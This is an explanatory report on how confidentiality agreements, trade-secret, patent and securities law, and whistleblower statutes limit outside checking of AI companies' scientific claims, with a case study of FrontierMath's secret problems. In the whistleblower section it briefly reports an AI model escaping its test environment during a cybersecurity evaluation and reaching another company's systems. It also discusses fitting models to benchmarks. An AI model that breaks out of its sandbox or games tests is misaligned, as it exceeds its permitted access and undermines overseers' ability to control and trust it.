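# Confidentiality agreements and the verification of AI companies' scientific claims

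## What a confidentiality agreement does and what checking a scientific claim requires

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a contract in which a person promises not to disclose specified information, usually in return for access to it. AI companies ask outside scientists, safety evaluators, business partners and public officials to sign NDAs before showing them unreleased models, unpublished results or building plans. They also announce scientific results that others want to check, and some of the people best placed to check those results have signed NDAs.

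Suppose a company has an AI-generated proof of an open conjecture in geometry and invites a specialist to read it before publication. She signs an NDA, spends two days reading the manuscript and comes to doubt one of its lemmas. Afterwards, she can tell colleagues that she visited the company, unless the agreement itself is secret. She can also repeat anything she knew beforehand, recommend published papers on the conjecture and give her views on AI in mathematics. She cannot state the theorem, sketch the method or name the lemma. If the agreement is broadly drafted, she cannot even say that she has doubts, because her opinion of the proof would reveal something about it. She also cannot ask a colleague whether the lemma is true, even one who has worked on similar lemmas for twenty years.

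If the company later publishes the proof, she may discuss the published text line by line. But she must still keep secret anything she saw that the company left out, which may include the failed runs, the hints that a company mathematician typed in and the computing bill.

### The working clauses

The public rarely sees the contracts that AI companies use for outside access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, describes these contracts as bespoke, with few common standards. But commercial NDAs generally follow a familiar structure and vary more in their wording.

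Most clauses in a confidentiality agreement depend on how it defines confidential information. A narrow definition lists specific items, such as a manuscript or a particular model's weights, while a broad one covers whatever passes between the parties. For *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, Kate Huangpu used public-records requests to find at least eight NDAs that Pennsylvania officials had signed for data-centre projects. Most of the NDAs did not define "confidential". One between Amazon and a state cabinet secretary defined it as anything "clearly marked on its face as 'confidential'" and anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential". A signer can see whether a page is marked, but has to guess how a court would later apply the "reasonably" test. A media lawyer told Huangpu that this kind of language "makes compliance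 difficult".

Exceptions normally leave a signer free to disclose information that was already public, that she already knew, or that she received lawfully from someone else. She may also use what she develops without drawing on the secret. This last exception is hard for a working scientist to rely on, because once she has read the company's proof, she will struggle to show that she developed her own next paper independently. A careful specialist may therefore decline to look at any result close to her own research, and the company then loses the reviewer who would have been most useful.

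Confidentiality agreements also normally exempt disclosures required by law, though the signer usually has to warn the company first so that it can object. A county commissioner in Pennsylvania signed an NDA after his solicitor told him and the company that the state's open-records law made it unenforceable. Huangpu reports that he still kept Amazon's name secret until the announcement. This is only one case, but it suggests that signing an NDA can keep a person quiet even when he doesn't expect a court to enforce it.

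A permitted-use clause limits what the signer may do with the information. If the stated purpose is "evaluating the result", she breaches the contract by borrowing the method for her own work, even if she tells no one. She may also breach it by running the manuscript through another company's model to look for errors.

Confidentiality obligations often last a few years, and longer for trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. When the work ends, a return-of-materials clause requires the signer to return or destroy her copies and frequently her notes as well, which leaves her with only her memory if someone later disputes the result.

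The usual remedies for breach are damages and an injunction, which is a court order to stay silent. In many contracts, the signer admits in advance that disclosure would cause harm that money cannot repair, which helps the company get the order quickly.

Some agreements also require signatories to keep the agreement's existence confidential. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described an extreme version, the exit agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. Even acknowledging the non-disclosure terms violated them, and anyone who violated them or refused to sign could lose vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the practice soon afterwards. Such a clause does harm out of proportion to the information it covers. Readers normally take an expert's silence about a result as a weak sign that she has no objection, but they cannot infer this if she may have signed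 an agreement she can't mention.

For checking a scientific claim, an NDA's definition of confidential information matters more than its duration, though negotiators tend to argue about duration. If an agreement permanently covers only model weights and source code, the geometer can tell her colleague the next morning that the lemma looks wrong. If it covers "all information disclosed in connection with the visit" for a year, she has to wait twelve months, and by then the company has made its announcement, newspapers have reported it and other researchers have begun to build on it. Vague wording makes this worse, because a prudent signer also keeps quiet about whatever might be covered. A spokesman for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, suggested to Huangpu that NDAs could have shorter terms or focus on specific topics. Limiting the topics would do more for anyone trying to check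 a claim, unless the one item covered is the proof itself, in which case only expiry or publication helps.

### Restrictions that resemble an NDA

A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, even when it rests entirely on public facts. An NDA restricts the disclosure of information, and it restricts opinions only if they would reveal that information. OpenAI's exit agreement contained both, and Piper reported that it forbade former staff from ever criticising the company.

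People bound by confidentiality requirements can still be free to comment publicly on AI companies' practices. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, the mathematician Martin Hairer (2026) explained the terms on which he and eight colleagues advise AI companies as the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). He wrote that they had signed nothing that limited their public statements "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". A week later, the group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models altogether.

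A press embargo is a promise to hold a story until an agreed hour, after which journalists can print everything. They mostly keep the promise because if they broke it, they would lose access to the next advance copy. Scientists sometimes get advance notice that works in much the same way. In the open letter *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, a group of researchers told theoretical computer scientists in October 2026 that OpenAI had informed them of a major result and planned to release the supporting documents. A few people knew about the result first, but only until the release. An NDA has no such release date unless the parties write one in.

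Terms of service are also a contract, but they mainly govern how a customer may use a product and what the company may do with the material she types in. A mathematician who pastes a draft into a chatbot has shown it to the company without an NDA to protect her. This became a public concern in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using OpenAI's products in their work on related equations. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company said that it had not accessed their specific user data while pursuing the proof, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped to improve its models. By default, OpenAI does not train on material from enterprise customers, but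 people with personal accounts have to opt out.

Government classification is a legal status that a state gives to information. Disclosing classified material can be a crime, whereas breaching an NDA is ordinarily a civil matter. A company can release a signer from its own NDA at any time, but it cannot declassify information.

### The four parts of a scientific claim

A company that announces a discovery is usually making four claims: that the result is correct, that others could reproduce it, that it was produced as described, and that it is new and important. Each claim needs different evidence, and a result can satisfy one while the others remain unverified. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) reports on an AI solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solution was correct but still raised concerns about checking, credit and openness.

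**Correctness** is a property of the artefact, which is the proof file, dataset, molecule or other product that others can inspect. It is easiest to check in mathematics, where a checker needs only the proof file. It is easier still when the proof is formal, meaning that it is written in a language such as Lean that a computer program can check step by step. The program confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to read the definitions and check that the formal theorem matches the announced one.

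The result behind the computer scientists' letter shows why. OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says, roughly, that no algorithm can solve every instance of a logic problem called 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, where n is the number of variables. A day later, while independent examination was still under way, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) compared the manuscript with the Lean documentation in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* and found two different bounds. In the Lean version, the number of steps is 2 raised to a power of order n(log log n)²/√(log n), times a polynomial factor. The manuscript has log log n instead of (log log n)², which makes the algorithm faster. Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either bound would refute the hypothesis, but the documented machine check does not cover the manuscript's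 bound. Readers could discover this only because OpenAI had published both documents.

Most AI-generated proofs so far give checkers less to work with. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's early October 2026 release of results on 372 open problems and found complete Lean certificates for 42% of them. When they wrote, days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs, a rate that Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

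An artefact can also be withheld without any company requiring it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes asking outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to understand its new results and who advised on how to release them. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the physics group chose to withhold the AI-produced material and write its own paper on the result. The group may well produce a better paper that way, but physicists outside it cannot check the result until it does. OpenAI conceded that its choice of shepherds "creates asymmetry of information".

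**Reproduction** means that other people follow the stated method and get the same result. For a candidate drug, this is nearly the same as correctness, since only a repeated measurement shows that the molecule does what the company reported. A proof, however, can be checked without repeating the process that produced it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that an unreleased model, while the company was evaluating it, disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Any competent geometer can check the disproof. But nobody outside the company could give the model the same problem again to see whether it would succeed a second time, and a reader needs to know that to judge a claim about the model's ability.

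**Provenance** is how a result was obtained: which model, what human help, what prior material, how many attempts and at what cost. The artefact gives almost no evidence of this, because a correct proof reads the same whether a model found it unaided or a mathematician supplied the key idea. Outsiders therefore depend on records that the company holds. AGMAI asks companies to publish, with each result, the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its chain of thought (the working it writes out on the way to an answer), the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks for an account of how the company came to try AI on that problem. In the October release, Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

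Outsiders can control part of the provenance by setting the questions. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research that had not been public, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. A model could not have copied those answers from published work. This limited secrecy helped the check, but the check could not show how much human help a company gave its model once the questions were out.

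**Novelty** here means that the result is new and that it matters. AI systems tend to retrieve forgotten proofs and present them as original. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* mentions a proof from the start-up Axiom Math that turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result. A thorough literature search catches some of these cases. Others come to light only when someone reads the argument and remembers it from an old paper, and nobody knows in advance who that will be. A reviewer under an NDA can search the literature alone but cannot show the argument to others. Importance is even harder to judge in private because it depends on what other specialists later do with the result.

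| Part of the claim | What an outsider needs | NDA clause that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The artefact and an exact statement of what it establishes | A definition that covers the artefact; return of materials |
| Reproduction | The method, and access to the model or equipment | Permitted use, when it rules out the signer's own experiments; a definition that covers the method |
| Provenance | Prompts, logs, records of human help, number of attempts, cost | A broad definition; a clause that hides the agreement, so that outsiders do not know whom to ask |
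| Novelty | A literature search and open discussion among specialists | The ban on sharing with third parties; long duration |

A company may let someone inspect sensitive material only if a confidentiality clause keeps it from other outsiders. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details of AI systems are legitimately confidential, and they propose that a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on company premises under a restrictive NDA. Those auditors could learn things about provenance that no published file contains. Their work amounts to independent verification, a check by people the claimant neither controls nor can silence, only if the contract also lets them publish an unfavourable conclusion without the company's consent.

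## Why companies ask for signatures and what the law still lets a signer say

A company that shows unpublished work to an outsider without an NDA can lose legal rights in it or have to announce it earlier than planned. Trade-secret, patent and securities law each create one of these risks.

Suppose a publicly traded AI company's model proposes a new solid electrolyte, a material that carries charge inside a battery. The company's laboratory makes a few grams and measures an unusually high conductivity. Before announcing the discovery, the company invites an outside chemist to inspect the sample, the synthesis recipe and the measurements, but its lawyers want her to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

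### Trade secrets

US federal law can protect almost any scientific or technical information that is valuable because it is secret, but only if the owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret" (United States Code, title 18, section 1839, *Definitions*, 2021). The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) similarly requires "reasonable steps". Neither test mentions NDAs, but when an owner shares information with an outsider, an NDA is the obvious measure and the easiest to prove in court.

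If the chemist signs and then passes the recipe to a battery manufacturer, she breaches her contract. She also commits misappropriation, because she learned the secret under a duty to keep it. The manufacturer is liable too if it knew, or had reason to know, where the recipe came from, so the company can sue it even though the two have no contract.

If she doesn't sign, she may have no duty to keep the company's secrets, unless a court finds that the circumstances implied a promise. Her unsigned visit also weakens the company's position against everyone else. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right. If a rival steals the recipe two years later, the rival's lawyers will ask who else had seen it and on what terms. One unsigned visit may not defeat the company's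 case, but it gives the rival's lawyers an argument that a short form would have prevented.

Trade-secret protection covers much more than the recipe. An archived prosecutors' manual, the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, calls the federal definition of a trade secret "very broad". The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, expressly includes costly research that proves a process will not work. If forty recipes failed before the company found one that worked, a rival would save money by knowing which forty to skip. A sceptical chemist would want the same list to judge whether the success was a fluke. Trade-secret law therefore gives the company a reason to withhold its failures even after it has published the success.

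Trade secret law does not stop other people from finding the secret honestly. The United States Code excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from "improper means", so once the electrolyte is on sale, any laboratory can buy some and analyse it. An NDA can be stricter. It can forbid the chemist to analyse a sample the company has given her, and it can cover information that would never qualify as a trade secret.

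Trade-secret protection has no fixed term. It ends when the information becomes generally known, which for a failed recipe may be never.

### Patents

An invention must be new to be patented, and the inventor's own disclosures can destroy its novelty. Under US law (35 U.S.C. 102), an invention is not new if it was in public use, on sale or otherwise available to the public before the filing date, but the inventor's own disclosures during the year before filing do not count. The European Patent Convention has no general grace period, so anything available to the public before the filing date counts against the applicant, with narrow exceptions for a recent abusive disclosure and for certain international exhibitions.

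In patent law, one person can count as "the public". In *Egbert v. Lippmann* (1881), an inventor had given a pair of corset springs to a woman who wore them for years under her clothes. The US Supreme Court held that this was public use because he had not asked her to keep the springs secret. The European Patent Office likewise treats information as public once it has reached one person who is free to pass it on.

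If the chemist signs, the visit doesn't count as a public disclosure and the company can file for a patent when it is ready. Without a signature, the company has at most a year to file in the United States if the visit was a public disclosure, and it may already have lost its chance at a European patent. Most companies want protection in both places, so their lawyers follow the European rule.

The company could also file first and invite the chemist afterwards. Once it has filed, it has no patent-related reason to hide anything that the application fully describes. Patent offices publish most applications eighteen months after the first filing, and the text must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it. Patent concerns therefore justify secrecy only for the weeks or months it takes to draft an application. They don't justify keeping a pure proof secret, because neither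 US nor European law allows a patent on mathematics as such.

Patents also make it harder to establish who or what made a discovery. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. If the company tells newspapers that its model discovered the electrolyte unaided, anyone challenging the patent could argue that no human invented it. Its patent lawyers would rather stress the staff chemists' contribution. The prompts and laboratory notebooks would help show which account is closer to the truth, but the NDA probably covers them.

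### Securities rules

Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", is a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule against giving favoured investors important news before the rest of the market. This is what "selective disclosure" means in *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The term does not refer there to releasing successes while keeping failures confidential. A company that deliberately gives certain people material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would think important, must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must do so promptly.

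The rule covers brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and shareholders who could foreseeably trade on the news. An ordinary academic chemist is none of these, so showing her the electrolyte doesn't trigger the rule, whether or not she signs. But if she owns the company's shares and seems likely to trade, or works part-time for a fund manager, showing it to her without a signed agreement could oblige the company to announce the discovery that day. Her signature removes that obligation, because the rule exempts anyone who "expressly agrees to maintain the disclosed information in confidence".

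The exemption also covers stock analysts, the people the rule was written to restrain. SEC staff answers reproduced in PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100* (2009) confirm that a company may give them material information if they agree to keep it confidential until it is public. They don't have to promise separately not to trade. A few analysts could therefore lawfully know about the electrolyte while no independent chemist did.

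Insider-trading law gives the company another reason to want a signature. In 2000 the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* adopted Regulation FD, along with rules on when trading on confidential information is illegal. Under one of those rules, Rule 10b5-2, agreeing to keep information confidential can create a duty that the signer breaches by trading on it. Courts have disagreed about whether a promise of secrecy is enough without a promise not to trade, so a careful company asks for both.

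Data-centre developers also use this argument. Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments are wrapped in secrecy* quotes their concern about "running afoul of insider trading rules" when they negotiate with local governments. Regulation FD gives them little support, since it doesn't cover disclosures to a county official unless he is also a certain kind of investor. The risk that an official might trade on the news is a better reason for confidentiality. Either justification ends when the company announces the news or the news stops mattering to investors. Both also apply only to material information, and a minor lemma or a failed side experiment is rarely material.

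### Competition and misuse

Companies also want secrecy for commercial reasons that don't depend on any statute. Adam Weaver, a property lawyer at Pillsbury (2026), said a data-centre developer needs to know that its information will be "protected and not released to competitors". He added that states and counties compete for investment, so they hesitate to reveal their offers before a deal is final. Louisiana's economic development secretary told reporters that without NDAs her agency's work "just doesn't happen".

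In research, confidentiality usually protects a head start. If the company has found a better way to search for materials, its lead lasts until rivals find the same method, and an outside chemist may be advising one of those rivals next month. The company therefore has good reason to withhold its search method, prompts and training techniques, for perhaps a year or two in a field that moves this fast. It has much less reason to withhold the composition of the electrolyte it has already announced, or to stop the chemist from giving her conclusion.

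The hardest cases concern details of how a discovery was made. Rivals could use the number of attempts and the computing bill to judge how efficient the model is, but everyone else needs the same figures to judge how impressive the discovery is. To limit what rivals learn while still informing the public, a company could publish rounded figures, or let an auditor see the exact ones and report whether the public account is fair. Pillsbury reports that some data-centre companies are already narrowing their NDAs, while lawyers warn that long secrecy leads to rumours and opposition.

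The danger of misuse is another reason for confidentiality, and it would apply even if the company had no competitors. An electrolyte is unlikely to be misused, but the same model might propose a nerve agent or find a way to break a widely used cipher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing a working attack before users have changed their systems puts those users at risk.

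The risk of misuse justifies withholding operational detail, such as a synthesis route or attack code, for as long as that detail remains dangerous. For a software flaw, this usually means until users have had time to install a fix. Replacing a cipher can take years, and a route to a nerve agent may never be safe to publish. The risk doesn't justify withholding facts that wouldn't make an attack easier, which usually include how many attempts the company's model made and how much help its staff gave.

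Trade-secret law is poorly suited to this purpose because it protects information that has economic value, and a dangerous recipe with no commercial use may have none. The NDA may then be the only private legal barrier to disclosure. If the parties copied a two-year term from a commercial template, the signer's duty could end while the information is still dangerous.

### Laws that override an NDA

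Several laws let someone who has signed an NDA disclose confidential information to certain people, mostly officials, for certain purposes.

The broadest federal provision for trade secrets is 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). It gives any individual immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the signer under the federal trade-secret statute. The text doesn't mention immunity from claims for breach of contract.

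Under SEC Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede an individual from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects outsiders as well as employees. It also applies to private companies, since they too can defraud their investors.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is narrower. It stops developers of the most capable models from using contracts to silence employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the threshold for reporting a danger, a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Employees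 may also report violations of SB 53 itself, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Congress has considered a lower threshold. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation if they report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their own superiors, and no contract could waive their rights. A worker who won a case could get her job back with double back pay.

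Supporters of the bill argue that existing law leaves gaps where the risks are greatest. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body, since she might not have been able to name a law that anyone was breaking. Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that companies' NDAs deter people from making such disclosures. The issue gained prominence in October 2026, when twenty House Democrats questioned OpenAI about three dismissed safety researchers. Constantin (2026) covers the dispute in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity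 incidents'*.

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists it as still in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, compared a defence bill passed by the full House with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. A Senate amendment takes effect only if senators adopt it and it survives negotiations with the House.

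Public-records laws work differently because they apply to documents held by public bodies. An agency generally cannot avoid these laws by signing an NDA, which is why the Pennsylvania commissioner's solicitor considered the commissioner's agreement unenforceable. But the laws usually exempt trade secrets and confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the federal exemption covers commercial information that its owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A signed NDA is good evidence of that assurance. Even when an agency must release a record, the official who signed the NDA may still not be free to discuss it.

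### When a signer thinks the published result is wrong

Suppose the chemist signed the agreement and thinks the conductivity figure the company has now published is wrong. What she can say depends on where her doubts come from.

If a signer's doubts come from the published paper, she doesn't need a whistleblower law to voice them. For example, the published X-ray pattern may match a compound that chemists have known for decades. The usual exception for public information lets her say so. She would be wise to cite the figure and the older literature, so that the company cannot easily claim she used what she learned on her visit.

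Her position is much worse if the doubts come from what she saw. Suppose the laboratory made a second batch that conducted a tenth as well as the first, but the paper reports only the first. Other chemists need to know this, and none of the US laws above clearly lets her tell them.

She could go to the SEC if she suspects that the company misled investors by hiding the second batch. Rule 21F-17 would protect her, and section 1833(b) would cover any trade secret she disclosed in confidence to report a suspected violation. But the company may believe that a contaminated furnace spoiled the second batch, and an honest scientific mistake is generally not fraud. Even if the SEC investigated, its staff would be looking for a securities violation and might never publish a finding about the material.

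SB 53 doesn't protect her, because she isn't an employee and a poorly performing electrolyte doesn't pose a catastrophic risk. The federal bill would cover her only if the company paid her for her work, and even then, poor conductivity isn't a security lapse or a danger to the public. A mistaken safety result is closer to the kind of problem both laws cover. If a company published test results indicating that its model could not help anyone make a pathogen, but a staff evaluator had seen it do so, the evaluator might well have a danger to report. To be protected, she would still have to report it to officials or superiors, since neither law covers an announcement to other scientists.

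Another proposal is a little more relevant to ordinary scientific claims. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The bill might help a laboratory technician who knew the company was advertising a false conductivity figure. It probably wouldn't help the visiting chemist, because the laboratory was never her workplace, and an honest error may not count as wrongdoing.

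European law gives a signer her best argument for speaking publicly. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to reject a trade-secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret while exercising freedom of expression, or who revealed misconduct to protect the public interest. The first ground applies even if the company did nothing illegal. But a national court would have to weigh her freedom of expression against the company's interests, and the company could still sue her for breach of contract.

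The chemist therefore has the best chance of protecting herself before the visit, when she can still refuse to sign. She could agree to keep the recipe secret and ask the company to add a sentence allowing her to say publicly whether the evidence she saw supports the announced result.

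## Research projects under confidentiality: benchmarks, partner data and withheld methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what AI models can do. Companies train models on text from the internet, so once the questions and answers are online, a model may score well because it has memorized them. The makers of the hardest benchmarks therefore keep most of their questions secret and ask question writers to sign NDAs.

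### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, announced the benchmark FrontierMath. It consisted of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer could check, and the hardest would take a specialist days. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

The mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems signed NDAs. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by one of Epoch's contractors, says they were also told not to email about the problems or work on them in the online tools Overleaf or Colab. Epoch later commissioned a harder set, Tier 4. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, the NDA for that set required contributors to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and inadvertently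 learn from it. This may have been overcautious, but it was only a small inconvenience for the contributors, and a leaked problem would have been useless for testing.

According to The Decoder, the NDAs covered only the problems. They left contributors free to disclose who was funding the benchmark, but most contributors didn't know.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms on which OpenAI paid for the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before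 OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December.

Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration. On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch acknowledged this in January, after the contractor's post. Until then, the public had no way of knowing that OpenAI owned the supposedly private test on which it had set a record. The contributors, who had avoided email to keep their problems away from AI companies' models, had been writing them for OpenAI.

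Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who had funded the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch later clarified that the contract would have allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it had told only some of them. The contract explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not why many contributors didn't know an AI company was involved.

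Keeping the problems secret made the scores more trustworthy, but hiding the funder's identity did not, since a model gains no advantage when the public knows who paid for the questions. OpenAI may not have wanted rivals to learn which skills it was measuring. That could justify keeping the news from rivals for a few months, but it was a poor reason to keep it from the people writing the problems, who might have refused the work or asked for different terms.

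### Whether access helped OpenAI's scores

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several readers told Epoch to get that in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise wouldn't reassure him much either, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it.

OpenAI could also benefit without breaking the promise. Suppose a company runs twenty versions of a model on the benchmark, keeps the one with the best score, makes twenty variations of it, and repeats the process. None of the problems enters the training data, but after enough rounds the company has fitted its model to the test. Several commenters on the post were more worried about this than about training.

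Outsiders can check whether access to a benchmark helped a model by using a holdout set of problems whose solutions the company never sees. If the model does much better on the problems its maker can see than on the holdout set, access probably helped. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that the holdout set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. He added that Epoch had not independently verified the 25% score, though he personally believed it was legitimate.

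When OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score, only OpenAI could vouch for it. Epoch AI had no part in the test runs, and its own tests of OpenAI's models later produced lower scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, or the difference may have come from testing on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the later 290. Outsiders couldn't tell which mattered, because OpenAI had published the score without the records of the run.

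By 2026 Epoch had a working holdout set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the scores of GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, on the two kinds of problem:

| Set | Problems whose solutions OpenAI could see | Score | Held-out problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. In Tiers 1–3, it did ten points worse on the held-out ones, but with only 53 of them, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The figures give no sign that access helped much, though the sets are too small to rule out a moderate advantage. The holdout in Tiers 1–3 is also limited because OpenAI has the statements of those 53 problems and could in principle have worked out the answers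 itself. A test of GPT-5.4 Pro can't establish how OpenAI obtained o3's score more than a year earlier.

Rival companies' scores are better evidence that models can solve such problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. OpenAI has exclusive access to the problems, so Anthropic could not have fitted its model to them in the way the critics feared. The benchmark is now nearly exhausted, but the secrecy did harm in December 2024, when people were using o3's result to judge how fast AI was improving without knowing how much of the evidence OpenAI controlled.

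### Errors in a secret test

Secrecy also made it harder to find mistakes in the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch released a second version a month later. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Companies and journalists had been quoting scores from the flawed test for a year and a half, while outside mathematicians could examine only the handful of problems that Epoch had published. One of those was worded incorrectly, and Epoch had marked several models wrong for correctly answering the question as written.

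Errors are common in other benchmarks too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physicists review six widely used physics benchmarks and found that most of the audited answers marked wrong were not errors in the models' physics. The graders had misjudged some answers, and some questions were ambiguous or had incorrect reference solutions. Corrections raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark from 47.3% to 78.7%. Publishing a benchmark's questions lets people other than its maker find such errors, though it doesn't guarantee that the questions are sound.

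A small group can also miss relevant literature. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. A specialist who had read it could have warned him, but he wasn't free to share the problem widely.

Protecting the questions also limits testing. To run a model on the benchmark, Epoch has to send the problems to whoever operates the computers. It tested one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through an American host, Fireworks, for data security. So many requests failed that Epoch tested the model on only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

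Some newer tests need secrecy only briefly. The First Proof project, which uses mathematicians' unpublished questions, ran its third round from 2 to 5 October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that the project published the complete record on 14 October, including the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referee reports, the costs and the system logs. The published questions can't be used for another test, so the project has to find new ones for every round. This takes a lot of work, but it lets anyone read the answers and dispute the grades.

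A test built on unsolved problems needs no secrecy, because there are no answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, asks models to prove or disprove 68 of Erdős's open problems in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly finished Tier 4, solved 3% of them, or about two, with a budget of $300 per problem.

Epoch AI has also changed its terms. It sells access to the programs that check solutions to a separate *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, and promises to offer that access uniformly rather than to one company. When xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no NDA and published the results, including a score of 2% on Tier 4. An AI company can evidently pay for a test without making the results less credible, if the payment is public and the company cannot block publication.

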